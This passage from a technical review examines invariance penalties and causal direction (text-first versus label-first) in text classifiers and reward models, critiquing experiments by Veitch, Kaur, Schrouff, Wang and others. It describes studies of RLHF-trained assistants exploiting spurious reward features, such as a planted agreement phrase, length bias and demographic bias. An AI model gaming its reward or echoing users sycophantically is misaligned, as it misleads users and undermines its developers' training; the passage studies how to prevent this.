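Joshi and colleagues also object that the main approach and results of the 2021 paper assume purely spurious associations. This is true of the minimax guarantee, but the label-conditional condition doesn't need that assumption when the label causes the text. The penalized classifiers' higher worst-group accuracy on MNLI probably means that they relied less on negation alone, without becoming invariant to it.

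The result may also depend on the model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to make small edits that remove a surface pattern from an MNLI pair while keeping the relation between the sentences. A program checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the meaning. These edits are much better counterfactuals than adjective swaps. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa did not depend on the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used. A designer should first check that the model depends on a pattern, because a penalty can't reduce a dependence that doesn't exist.

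### Did the experiments isolate causal direction?

The Amazon tests support matching the penalty to the causal graph, but they are weaker evidence about direction than they seem, because the source of the association changed along with the direction. In both anticausal datasets, the association came from selection, through resampling on the label and the nuisance. In the causal dataset, it came from the vote threshold.

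For the star ratings, the theory prescribes the label-conditional penalty in either causal direction. Even if reviewers wrote first and then chose a rating to fit the text, the suffix couldn't affect the rating. The resampling would then be purely spurious selection on text-first data, for which the theory prescribes the same penalty. The same holds for the clothing tags as long as sentiment doesn't affect them.

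The helpfulness votes provide better evidence about direction. Veitch and colleagues describe the association between the nuisance and the label as confounding, although their threshold is closer to a direct effect of the nuisance on the label. Under either description, the text-first graph implies marginal independence and a label-first graph would not, and the marginal penalty did better. However, they first dropped some reviews without votes, so inclusion depended partly on how readers had responded. If sentiment influenced the votes, this filter would make even the marginal condition only approximate.

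All four directions also rest on argument, and some of the arguments are stronger than others. Helpfulness votes clearly come after the text, but it is less clear that star ratings do. In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to determine the direction for each review separately. They reasoned that people who weigh up an experience as they write should give a rating close to the average sentiment of their sentences. People who start from an overall impression and then justify it should give a rating closer to the average sentiment of their most intense sentence and their last one. By this measure, 54% of 2,582 Amazon reviews fitted the text-first account and 46% the rating-first account.

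This evidence is indirect, because Lyu and colleagues didn't ask the reviewers how they reached their ratings. The peak-end rule, the psychological finding behind the work, describes how people remember experiences, and it may not show whether the rating or the text came first. But the result makes it hard to assume that all star ratings have the same causal direction.

Researchers disagree about the direction of the causal arrow between text and label in MNLI. Joshi and colleagues' graph lets each word affect the label, because the meaning of the sentences determines the right answer. Veitch and colleagues draw the arrow from label to text, because their graph describes how annotators produced the sentences. Their graph is the relevant one for choosing a penalty, since the association between negation and contradiction arose while the annotators were writing.

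### Why one penalty can't suit every dataset

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence condition is valid for every way a nuisance can be associated with a label. Even if the core always causes the label, the right condition is marginal when the label and nuisance share a cause, and label-conditional when the label causes the nuisance. An algorithm that always enforces the same condition must therefore fail on some dataset, even with only one nuisance.

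The theorem is mainly a reason for caution when the text comes before the label. In an appendix, Kaur and colleagues reverse the arrow so that the label causes the core features. Holding the label fixed then works whether the label and the nuisance are linked by a common cause, by selection, or because the label causes the nuisance. A designer who is sure that the label came first therefore has a much easier choice, provided nothing else connects the core features to the nuisance.

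The theorem was also tested on three artificial datasets, in all of which the core causes the label. The label-conditional penalty did better when the label caused the nuisance and when selection linked the label and the nuisance. The unconditional penalty did better when the label and the nuisance had a common cause. Because the core causes the label in all three datasets, this test separates the source of the association from causal direction, which the Amazon tests could not do.

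A test on photographs of toys shows the size of the effect. The task was to name the toy's category, with lighting as the nuisance variable. Lighting depended strongly on category in the training set but not in the test set. The training images came from two sources with different toys, so source and content were also associated.

| What the penalty holds fixed when comparing lighting conditions | Test accuracy |
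|---|---|
| No penalty | 65.5% |
| Nothing (marginal) | 72.7% |
| Source | 76.2% |
| Label | 79.7% |
| Label and source | 85.4% |

Only the last penalty is right for this graph, but all the wrong ones beat training without a penalty, so an improvement over an ordinary classifier is weak evidence that a designer has chosen the right condition. Varying the weight λ was more informative. As λ increased, accuracy fell below 40% with the source-only penalty but stayed about the same with the correct one. Kaur and colleagues also tuned every method on data resembling the test set, which may have helped the wrong penalties because the tuning could select a harmless weight. A designer usually can't tune this way, because they don't know what the shifted data will look like.

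### Balancing the data first

*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest repeat of the Amazon experiments. D'Amour, from the 2021 team, is a coauthor. They trained BERT to predict helpfulness votes, with artificial suffixes on common words as the nuisance. With a medium or strong marginal penalty, accuracy stayed nearly constant as the association between suffix and label changed. This supports the 2021 result for text-first data, using a nuisance that can't affect readers.

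They then tested whether it helps to balance the data beforehand, so that label and nuisance are independent. Makar and D'Amour's weighting method, which is valid for label-first data, does this before applying the marginal penalty. With balancing, medium penalties made accuracy on the helpfulness votes less stable, and accuracy was lower than without balancing at similar penalty weights.

The reason is that balancing treats examples differently according to their labels, and in text-first data the label is a collider. In the earlier example of readers who approve good responses and long ones, half of the responses of each length are good. After balancing, 42% of the long responses are good, compared with 58% of the short ones. A perfect score would then violate the marginal condition, so the penalty would remove useful information. The marginal penalty may therefore no longer apply to a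 judged preference dataset that has been balanced by length.

Schrouff and colleagues also found cases where the label-conditional penalty failed on data they treated as label-first. In one, the task was to classify handwritten digits as small or large, and two nuisances, colored noise and the position of a green cross, were associated with the label. Penalizing only the noise left accuracy in the worst group at chance, apparently because the classifier relied on the cross.

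In another experiment, Schrouff and colleagues trained a classifier to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with perceived gender as the nuisance. The penalty reduced the difference in error rates between genders from 0.243 to 0.001 on their measure, but accuracy in the worst group fell from 31.4% to 14.6%. Training on balanced data without a penalty gave a worst-group accuracy of 67.4%. A classifier can have equal error rates across genders and still get one label wrong for almost everyone. They suspect that another, unrecorded nuisance was involved.

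### A method that doesn't need the direction

The most recent evidence partly conflicts with earlier findings. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested invariant risk minimization (IRM), which requires neither a causal direction nor a record of the nuisance. It does need at least two training sets in which the nuisance predicts the label to different degrees. IRM penalizes a classifier whenever multiplying all of its scores by a constant would reduce its loss on one of the sets. A classifier that relies on the nuisance tends to be overconfident where the nuisance is weakly associated with the label and underconfident where the association is strong, so IRM penalizes it.

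Grunenwald and colleagues planted words associated with the label in three datasets. They treat two of these, helpfulness votes and news topics, as causal and the third, film genres, as anticausal. In each dataset, they created the association in three ways: by letting the label determine the planted word, through a common cause, and through selection. When the association reversed in the test set, IRM was more accurate than ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training set, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate. They conclude that IRM's success depends less on how the association arose than on whether the training sets show that it is unstable.

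This doesn't contradict Kaur and colleagues' theorem, since they proved only that a fixed condition must fail somewhere. In their own test with the toys, IRM reached just 66.7%, barely better than training without a penalty. Grunenwald and colleagues didn't compare IRM with the marginal and label-conditional penalties. They also trained only a final layer on top of a fixed language model, so their results may not carry over to reward models, whose developers usually adjust the whole network.

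IRM does not require knowing the causal direction, but it has other requirements. The spurious association must differ in strength between the two training sets, or the method reduces to ordinary training. For label-first data, the share of each label must also be the same in both sets. A designer with a single preference dataset would have to divide it so that the influence of length varies while everything useful stays constant, which takes some knowledge of how the pairs arose.

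Results were more mixed for more realistic nuisances. In short biographies where gender was associated with profession, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8% when the association was reversed. When the nuisance was the name of a well-known actor in a film review, a strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. An actor's name, unlike a meaningless suffix, already has associations for the language model, and suppressing its influence seems to have also removed some useful information.

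## Whether the direction can be detected from the data

A designer who has preference pairs but no record of how they were collected doesn't know which invariance condition to enforce. The record would matter less if the designer could tell from the texts and labels alone which came first.

### One table, two histories

*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) describes a construction that shows how little two variables reveal about causal direction. Take the earlier label-first example, where half of the responses are chosen, and 80% of chosen but only 20% of rejected responses are long. A program can reproduce this dataset's table of lengths and labels by drawing either the label or the length first. If it draws the length first, it makes half of the responses long and has a simulated reader choose 80% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones. Either way, 40% of responses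 are long and chosen, 40% are short and rejected, and the other two combinations make up 10% each.

More data would only measure these shares more precisely. But padding a short response raises its chance of approval from 20% to 80% in the second history and has no effect in the first. The same construction works for whole texts, and adding length as a third variable doesn't help because the text already determines its length.

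Detecting the direction requires an assumption about how causes produce effects. For numerical data, a common assumption is that the effect equals some function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. Schölkopf and colleagues explain that data can fit this form in at most one direction, except in special cases such as a linear function with Gaussian noise.

A yes-or-no label can't usefully fit the assumption that noise is independent of the cause. If a text has a 90% chance of approval, the noise is either +0.1 or −0.9, and if it has a 50% chance, the noise is either +0.5 or −0.5. The noise therefore depends on the text even when the text is the cause. Ni warns more generally that some assumptions that identify the direction when a variable has several categories stop being informative when it has only two.

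### Independent causal mechanisms

A broader assumption is the principle of independent causal mechanisms. It holds that knowing how a cause is produced doesn't help us infer how it leads to its effect, or vice versa, and that changing one process doesn't change the other. Jin and colleagues give the example of one person who thinks up questions and another who answers them. We can't infer how the second person would answer from the first person's choice of questions, and either could be replaced without changing the other. The questions and answers are still strongly associated, because only the processes that produce them are independent.

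P(cause) contains no information about P(effect | cause). But P(effect) and P(cause | effect) usually share information, because each depends on both P(cause) and P(effect | cause).

Suppose a model told to be helpful writes about 400 words and a model told to be unhelpful writes about 90. Even without labels, the texts fall into two groups by length, and the gap between them is a good guess at the boundary between chosen and rejected. If readers supply the labels instead, the texts may form the same two groups, but the groups don't show whether readers care about length.

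This suggests that semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled texts to a small labelled dataset, should help a model predict labels mainly when the label came first. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) states that such learning should be impossible in the causal direction but is possible in principle in the anticausal one. Real inputs can be more complicated, as Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025) note in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*. In RLCD data, for instance, the label affects the response but not the prompt, so extra prompts without responses should reveal nothing about the labels.

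The second prediction is that domain adaptation, which adapts a model trained on one kind of data to another, should work well in the causal direction, because readers' tastes should stay the same when they see a new pool of texts. In label-first data, a change in the texts may come with a change in P(label | text), the relation the model has to learn.

Schölkopf and colleagues checked the first prediction against published results, including 31 regression datasets. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven datasets they considered anticausal (p = 0.0156) and made little difference in the nine they considered causal (p = 0.65). However, they also counted confounded datasets as anticausal, because a common cause can also make the inputs informative about the labels. A gain from unlabelled text therefore doesn't show whether the data are label-first or judged but confounded.

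### Description lengths in translation

If the two processes share no information, the shortest description of a dataset should describe the cause first and then the effect given the cause. Describing them in the opposite order may repeat information. With K as the length of the shortest program that produces something, the principle implies, up to a constant, that

K(P(cause)) + K(P(effect | cause)) ≤ K(P(effect)) + K(P(cause | effect)).

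Nobody can compute K in general, so Jin and colleagues measured how well language models compress the data. They split each dataset into ten parts of increasing size, trained a model on the parts already encoded, and used its predictions to encode the next part, which takes fewer bits when the predictions are better.

They applied this to translations whose original language they could establish, such as speeches in the European Parliament. The table shows the total length in kilobits for each order.

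| Original → translation | Original encoded first | Translation encoded first |
|---|---|---|
| English → Spanish | 2,080 | 2,427 |
| Spanish → English | 3,403 | 3,590 |
| English → French | 524 | 590 |
| French → English | 759 | 703 |
| Spanish → French | 759 | 811 |
| French → Spanish | 721 | 761 |

Encoding in the causal order gave the shorter total in five of the six datasets. This is suggestive, but six fair coins would give at least five heads 11% of the time, and Jin and colleagues describe testing significance here as an open problem. They suggest that the exception may come from the dataset's small size or from confounding through shared grammar and meaning. In both English–French datasets, encoding English first gave the shorter total whichever language was the original, so the method's answer for that pair did not depend on the true direction.

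### Gains from unlabelled data and from adaptation

Jin and colleagues tested the semi-supervised prediction on artificial data whose causal direction they controlled. They encrypted English sentences by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, then added random noise to the side they had chosen as the effect. Unlabelled data raised BLEU, a measure of how closely an output matches a reference text, by 1.84 and 4.05 points when the model predicted the effect, and by 38.02 and 38.01 points when it predicted the cause.

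The design may partly explain such a large difference. The models trained on unlabelled data by learning to remove noise, which is also what predicting a clean cause from a noisy effect requires. A model that predicts the effect has to predict random noise, so this training can help it much less.

They also collected published results on tasks such as parsing, summarization and sentiment classification. The table gives the mean improvement, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

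| Source of improvement | Causal tasks | Anticausal tasks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled data | 0.04 ± 4.23 (55 tasks) | 1.70 ± 2.05 (50 tasks) | 0.011 |
| Domain adaptation | 5.18 ± 6.57 (22 tasks) | 1.26 ± 1.79 (11 tasks) | 0.023 |

Both differences are in the predicted direction. Jin and colleagues caution that uneven research effort across tasks may have amplified them, that selection bias may have affected them, and that confounding can make causal and anticausal tasks look more alike. Some of the gap may also come from differences between the tasks themselves, since their scheme classifies parsing as causal and sentiment classification as anticausal.

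Jin and colleagues propose using description lengths, semi-supervised gains and adaptation gains to infer the direction when nobody knows how a dataset was collected. This is difficult for a single dataset because the results vary so much between tasks. If semi-supervised gains on causal tasks were normally distributed with the mean and spread above, about 35% of causal tasks would gain more than the average anticausal task.

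### Why preference labels are a harder case

Jin and colleagues chose translation for the description-length test because its two sides are alike, whereas a classification label comes from a small set. A preference label has only two values, so it takes at most one bit to encode. Suppose a pair of responses contains 600 tokens and a language model needs two bits per token, so the texts take 1,200 bits. If the model that encodes the texts without labels happens to be 1% more efficient than the one that encodes them with labels, the total changes by 12 bits, far more than the label contains.

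Some tests for causal direction work on variables of different types. *Causal Inference on Multivariate and Mixed-Type Data* (2017) introduces one that compares the complexity of the two directions and can handle, for example, the altitude of a place and whether mountain hares can live there. But Maeda, Shimizu and Matsui (2025) argue in *Density Ratio-based Causal Discovery from Bivariate Continuous-Discrete Data* that such comparisons are hard to make fairly because continuous and discrete variables carry different amounts of information.

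One method looks at how the ratio between two distributions changes, which for preference data would mean comparing how common each length is among chosen and rejected responses. If length causes the label by pushing it over a threshold, the ratio should only rise or only fall as length increases. If the label causes length, the ratio will usually both rise and fall, unless the two distributions have the same shape and differ only in position. The method also counts that case as evidence that the label causes length.

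Suppose one model's responses average 400 words with a standard deviation of 100, and another's average 300 with a standard deviation of 200. If both lengths are normally distributed and the first model's responses are always chosen, the ratio of chosen to rejected responses at a given length rises until about 433 words and then falls. But readers who dislike both very short and very long answers could produce the same curve. The method also assumes that length and label have no common cause. That assumption fails if readers reward thoroughness and thorough answers tend to be long.

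Detection is unreliable even for ordinary pairs of numerical variables. *One Ruler* (Stienstra, 2026), a preliminary working paper, compared several methods on about 100 real pairs with known directions. The best method was right 77.2% of the time when it had to decide every case. The paper's own compression method was right 74.7% of the time, but only 50.6% of the time on simulated pairs where a hidden common cause explained the association.

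On categorical data, the compression method was always right when the cause fully determined the effect and always wrong when one cause could have many effects. Stienstra concludes that the method detects which variable is more predictable from the other. A text may largely determine its label, but the label "chosen" never determines the text, so a method like this would probably identify the text as the cause in every preference dataset.

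### Evidence from reward models

Nobody appears to have published a test of causal direction on a preference dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, for example, assume that texts cause labels. Several papers measure the gains that Jin and colleagues propose as clues to the direction, but for other purposes.

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one-sixteenth of a preference dataset. They then used the model to label the remaining pairs and retrained it on the labels it was most confident about. After three rounds, its RewardBench score had risen from 68.83 to 84.19, close to the 86.21 it reached when trained on all the original labels.

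The data pooled eight sources, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, whose labels depend on judgements of finished responses. Yet this large gain, if used as a test of direction, would suggest that the labels came first. Confounding could explain some of the gain, as could knowledge that the language model already had and that self-training helped it apply. Lyu and colleagues point out that earlier evidence on causal direction came from models trained from scratch on data with a single direction. Modern reward models start from language models already trained on vast amounts of unlabelled text.

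*GRAM* (2025) also reports gains from training a reward model on unlabelled responses, and *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts reward models to new domains with few or no labels. Neither compares text-first with label-first data.

A fairer comparison would keep the texts the same and change only the source of the labels. Geng and colleagues' delta-learning texts would allow this, since they have both the original labels and GPT-4o's. But the two sets mostly agree, so if unlabelled texts help a reward model tell the two models' texts apart, they should help it predict both sets, even though only the original labels came before the texts.

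### What traces can reveal

Some collection processes leave recognisable traces in the data. In *Machine Translation Models are Zero-Shot Detectors of Translation Direction*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2024) note that translations tend to be simpler than originals, so a translation should be easier to predict from its original than the reverse. They compared the probabilities that translation models assigned in each direction, and identified the original in 82–96% of documents for machine translations and 60–81% for human ones, depending on the model.

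Delta-learning pairs may also be recognizable by their formatting. Curci and colleagues found that formatting alone can be enough to separate chosen from rejected answers. A designer who saw this in an undocumented dataset might reasonably suspect that two fixed models wrote the responses. The pattern wouldn't prove that the label came first, because a judge who consistently preferred one model's answers would also produce it.

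The closest precedent for text with labels is Lyu and colleagues' attempt to classify individual reviews as text-first or rating-first. They classified about half of Amazon reviews, 56% of Yelp reviews and 39% of app reviews as text-first. As indirect support, they report that language models often predicted ratings better when the prompt described the causal story that matched the review's classification. This held for five of six models on reviews classified as rating-first, but only three of six on those classified as text-first.

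A designer can sometimes rule out an independence condition without knowing the direction. Suppose the designer is confident that length doesn't affect some measurable property of the responses, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. This property must then satisfy any condition that an invariant score must satisfy. If correctness differs between long and short responses with the same label, the label-conditional condition is wrong for that dataset. If correctness differs by length overall, the marginal condition is wrong. Passing the check doesn't confirm a condition, because other useful properties may behave differently. It also doesn't reveal the direction, because filtered judged data can satisfy the same condition as label-first data.

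### Recording the direction

Jin and colleagues recommend that people who collect language data record its causal direction. Collectors can either gather data in only one direction and say so in the documentation, or combine directions and label each example with its direction. Labeling each example suits preference datasets that mix sources.

The right invariance condition depends on why the label and the nuisance are associated as well as on the causal direction, so the designer needs more than a mark reading "causal" or "anticausal". A useful record for each pair would name the model or person that wrote each response, any instruction that differed between the two, and who or what assigned the label. It would also describe any filter, including how many pairs it removed, and keep the original label if a judge later replaced it. Developers have most of this information when they create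 the pairs, and saving it then is much easier than inferring it later.

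## Experiments on reward models

Such records are only worth keeping if the choice of penalty matters for reward models as well as for text classifiers. *Beyond Reward Hacking* provides the most direct evidence. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with each penalty and tested four kinds of nuisance: a phrase of agreement, length, the topics mentioned in a review, and demographic terms. They built their datasets in different ways, so the results offer a rough check on the theory, though Wang and colleagues didn't set out to test causal direction and don't discuss label-first data.

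### The graph and the two penalties

Wang and colleagues' graph, described earlier, has a direct arrow from the nuisance to the label and implies marginal independence. Their argument for this condition follows Veitch and colleagues but contains a notation error. They write T^(Z,⊥) for the core, T^(L,⊥) for the surface and T^(Z∧L) for the overlap, and infer the condition from the claim that T^(L,⊥) is independent of the nuisance. This claim can't be right, because the surface consists of things the nuisance affects, such as filler. The claim does hold for the core, and the argument works once T^(Z,⊥) replaces T^(L,⊥).

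In the caption to their graph, Wang and colleagues also describe the overlap as influenced by both the nuisance and the label. This implies an arrow from the label into the text, which belongs to the label-first graph, where the marginal condition wouldn't follow. The wording is probably loose, since they otherwise treat labels as people's reactions to finished responses. More importantly, Veitch and colleagues derive the marginal condition only for data without selection, a restriction Wang and colleagues don't mention.

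Their binned MMD penalty compares scores in the formula for the training objective, but elsewhere they describe it as comparing the model's internal representations of the texts. That would be stricter, because a representation that is independent of length makes the scores independent of it too, but scores can be independent of length even if the representation isn't.

The label-conditional version, which they added for practical reasons, applies the same penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses. They also define a marginal penalty for DPO's implicit reward but report no results for it.

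All four tests started from Llama 3 8B. Wang and colleagues trained it to imitate the chosen responses, fitted a reward model, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the resulting assistant's reward. Most of their results describe the final assistant, so they are indirect evidence about the reward model.

### A planted phrase of agreement

In the sycophancy test, each prompt asked a question and added a tentative answer from the user, who was "really not sure". The tentative answer was always correct. Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen response with 80% probability and of the rejected response with 20% probability. The dataset was small, with 1,727 examples.

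The user was always right, so the phrase was true wherever it appeared. The test therefore measures reliance on a stock phrase and provides little evidence about whether an assistant would endorse a user's mistake.

After reinforcement learning, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. Averaged over three runs, the share was 92.67% with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the marginal penalty and 19.78% with the label-conditional penalty.

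The measure could be exaggerating these large gaps. An assistant that used the phrase in 49 of every 50 responses might score zero. If every response had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, the three results would correspond to chances of about 99.8%, 99.1% and 96.8%. The chance surely varies by prompt, so the real gap may be much wider, but the published percentages don't show its size.

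The results also lack a useful baseline. An invariant reward would neither encourage nor discourage the phrase, so the natural comparison is with the assistant before reinforcement learning. That assistant had already learned the phrase from the chosen responses, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often it used the phrase.

### Length

In the length experiments, they used preference data from AlpacaFarm, where judges compare finished responses. They varied the number of length bins (10, 20 or 30), the weight of the penalty (from 0.1 to 100) and the strength of the restraint that keeps the assistant close to its starting point, testing 60 combinations in all. For comparison, they trained 56 assistants on an ordinary reward model, most of them with a deduction for each extra unit of length.

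The paper plots each assistant's win rate against the model it started from. Both penalties did better than the simple deduction, but the paper doesn't rank one above the other.

Wang and colleagues also had reward models rank 50 responses to each prompt. As they increased the weight of the penalty, shorter responses moved up the ranking. They reasonably interpret this as a reduction in length bias, but an invariant reward would not favour short responses either, and a strong penalty could make a reward model do so.

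The penalty was probably noisy as well. A batch contained 128 pairs, so each of 30 bins would hold about nine responses on average, or about four after separating chosen from rejected. The batch was also split across several processors, with 16 pairs on each. If each processor calculated its own penalty, many bins would have been almost empty.

### Concepts in reviews

The third test used reviews of businesses (Yelp), films (IMDB) and shoes (Amazon). Wang and colleagues filtered the data to tie positive reviews to particular concepts. In the Yelp data, for instance, every remaining positive review mentioned food. The prompt was an instruction to classify a review as positive or negative. The correct word was the chosen response, and the incorrect word was the rejected one.

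They measured accuracy on reviews with and without each concept. They also measured a bias score, which is positive if the concept makes the assistant more likely to answer "positive" and negative if less likely. The table averages the results over the three concepts in each dataset, ignoring the sign of the bias.

| Dataset | Reward model | Accuracy without concept | Accuracy with concept | Size of bias |
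|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Ordinary | 69.0% | 70.1% | 13.9 |
| Yelp | Marginal | 97.2% | 97.7% | 3.8 |
| Yelp | Label-conditional | 98.1% | 98.6% | 0.6 |
| IMDB | Ordinary | 74.4% | 73.9% | 18.2 |
| IMDB | Marginal | 87.9% | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| IMDB | Label-conditional | 60.6% | 57.6% | 6.2 |
| Amazon | Ordinary | 59.5% | 67.0% | 9.9 |
| Amazon | Marginal | 58.3% | 65.3% | 2.3 |
| Amazon | Label-conditional | 84.2% | 82.4% | 1.8 |

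The label-conditional penalty gave the smaller bias for eight of the nine concepts, all except shoe size. On IMDB, though, it reduced the assistant's accuracy to 58%, much lower than with the ordinary reward model. With only two possible answers, 58% is not far above guessing, and an assistant that guesses shows no bias towards any concept, so the low bias on IMDB is not strong evidence in favor of the penalty.

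The weight of the penalty may explain some of these differences. Wang and colleagues used label-conditional weights of 0.1 for Yelp and Amazon and 0.3 for IMDB, where accuracy collapsed. Their marginal weights were 0.5 for Yelp, 1 for Amazon and 3 for IMDB. The two penalties are on different scales, so the weights alone are not enough to tell whether one was effectively stronger.

### Discrimination

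For the last test, they took the 35,567 HH-RLHF records that contained demographic keywords and used 90% of them for training. They combined four age groups, three gender groups and five racial groups into 60 bins, which gives 1,770 distinct pairs of bins to compare. The keywords are crude. "Old" and "white", for example, often describe things other than people.

They tested the assistants on hypothetical decisions, such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant. Some versions of each question stated the person's age, race and gender, while others gave only an age and a name that suggested race and gender. The scores below measure how strongly these characteristics influenced the decision, so lower is better.

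| Assistant | Characteristics stated | Age and name only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.007 | 0.334 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.018 | 0.224 | 0.121 |
| Marginal penalty | 0.009 | 0.107 | 0.058 |
| Label-conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.158 | 0.084 |

The marginal penalty did best on average, and its entire advantage over the label-conditional penalty came from the questions with names. On those questions, the marginal penalty gave a better score than the label-conditional one for gender (0.070 versus 0.264) but a worse score for race (0.213 versus 0.181). For gender, the label-conditional penalty also did worse than the ordinary reward model, which scored 0.181. On general requests from HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's comparisons with the ordinary assistant suggested that neither penalty reduced quality much.

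### Does the better penalty match how the data were made?

Wang and colleagues treat the difference between the two versions as a trade-off for future investigation. The theory suggests that the better penalty may be the one that matches how the label and the nuisance became associated, an explanation their paper doesn't consider.

| Test | How label and nuisance are related | Condition the theory implies | Version that did better |
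|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase of agreement | Researchers inserted the phrase according to the label | Label-conditional | Label-conditional |
| Length | Judges compared finished responses | Marginal | Not reported |
| Concepts | Both responses share the concept, so there is no association | Both | Varies |
| Demographic terms | Raters compared finished responses; many terms may be in the shared prompt | Marginal, or both | Marginal |

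The phrase test fits this explanation best. The label determined whether a response received the phrase, so the label caused the nuisance. Holding the label fixed blocks the path between the phrase and the rest of the response. This holds whether the responses came before or after their labels, so the test concerns the order of label and nuisance more than the order of label and text. Kaur and colleagues found the same result in image experiments where the label caused the nuisance.

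In the experiment, however, the wrong penalty produced more of the phrase than the right one, although it should have produced less if fully enforced. Suppose chosen responses contain correct answers, and a correct answer adds one point to the score. With the inserted phrase, 80% of responses containing it are chosen, compared with 20% of those without it, so an invariant reward would average 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. A reward model could satisfy the marginal condition by deducting 0.6 points for the phrase, and an assistant trained on that reward should avoid the phrase altogether.

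The marginal penalty may have been too weak to remove the original preference for the phrase, or the reward model may have been poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and so had little to offset. Either explanation would reconcile the result with the theory, but the frequency of the phrase does not measure invariance. Wang and colleagues could have measured invariance directly by deleting the phrase from a response, which gives its exact counterfactual, and checking how much the score changed.

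The concept test can't distinguish between the two invariance conditions. Both responses to a prompt share the same review, so a concept is as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones. The proof that the conditions conflict requires the label to be associated with the nuisance, and here it isn't. A score of 1 for the correct word and 0 for the incorrect word satisfies both conditions.

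The penalties can still behave differently for a reason unrelated to causal direction. A reward model could give 1 to "positive" and 0 to "negative" when a review mentions food, and do the opposite when it doesn't. The score for each word then depends only on whether the review mentions food. The marginal penalty is zero because half of the responses score 1 and half score 0 in both cases. The label-conditional penalty can detect the problem if some negative reviews mention food, because the correct word, "negative", scores 0 for those reviews and 1 for negative reviews that don't mention food.

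This might explain why the marginal penalty barely changed accuracy on Amazon reviews, but not why it helped so much on Yelp and IMDB. The more accurate of the two penalties on IMDB was also the less accurate on Amazon, although Wang and colleagues prepared both datasets in the same way. Something other than the origin of the labels must have a large effect on these results.

Similar doubts apply to the demographic test. Raters judged the HH-RLHF responses after reading them, so the marginal condition is the natural choice, and the marginal penalty did better. But if a user asks for advice about an elderly neighbour, the keyword is in the prompt, so both responses share it. To the extent that the records share keywords in this way, an invariant reward would satisfy both conditions here too.

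That leaves two tests of the explanation, one of them weak. Both results are consistent with it, but that would happen by chance a quarter of the time if each penalty were equally likely to come out ahead. The explanation was also fitted to results that were already known. The main reason to believe it is still the theory, with some support from the classifier experiments.

A cleaner experiment would insert the same phrase in two ways. In one dataset, the label would determine which responses receive the phrase. In the other, the phrase would be added at random, and judges known to favor it would then choose between the responses. Both arms would use the same prompts, the same range of penalty weights and the deletion test as the measure. Any reversal in the ranking of the two penalties would then be much easier to attribute to how the data were made.

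### Splitting the text into causal and non-causal factors

Wang and colleagues' penalties require a designer to name and measure the nuisance. Some later methods try to learn which features of a text should get credit, and they rely on their own assumptions about causal direction.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that hidden variables generate each text. Given a measured nuisance such as length, they define the "bias-free" variables as the largest set that is independent of it, and train the reward model on those alone. This definition imposes the marginal condition. In label-first data where chosen responses are both longer and more accurate, accuracy and length are statistically dependent, so the method would discard accuracy as spurious.

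They also prove that when nobody has measured the nuisance, using several labellers can recover the features that influence all of them. This works only if no spurious feature affects every labeller. If they all like long answers, length will be wrongly counted as a genuine preference.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a reward model that requires neither a measured nuisance nor several labellers. A language model turns the prompt and response into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. An encoder then splits the embedding into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512, and the score depends only on the causal part.

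Three further components shape the split:

- A decoder has to reconstruct the original embedding from the two parts together, so that information missing from one tends to end up in the other.
- An adversary tries to predict the preference from the non-causal part, while the encoder learns to make it fail.
- A penalty on each part limits how much information it can carry.

Yang and colleagues' stated goal is a reward that is independent of the non-causal factors, which has the form of the marginal condition. Their graph has no preference label, but in their theoretical analysis the causal factors generate the reward. They therefore assume the text-first direction without comparing it with the alternative.

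It isn't clear why this procedure should put length in the non-causal part. If longer responses usually win, length predicts the preference, so the adversarial training pushes it out of the non-causal part and the Bradley-Terry loss favours including it in the causal part. Both do the same with accuracy. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors can be recovered, but the proof assumes several environments that change only the spurious factors, and a learned representation whose distribution is the same in all of them. Their training procedure doesn't use separate environments, so it doesn't enforce that assumption.

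CausalRM nonetheless outperformed an ordinary reward model. On mathematics problems like those in training, it picked the correct solution in 70.1% of pairs, compared with 67.9% for the ordinary model. On other mathematics benchmarks, the figures were 85.6% and 83.0%. In dialogue, accuracy rose by similar amounts, from 70.6% to 72.3% on data like that in training and from 59.7% to 62.3% on other data. After reinforcement learning, an assistant trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of mathematics problems like those in training, compared with 67.8% for one trained with the ordinary model.

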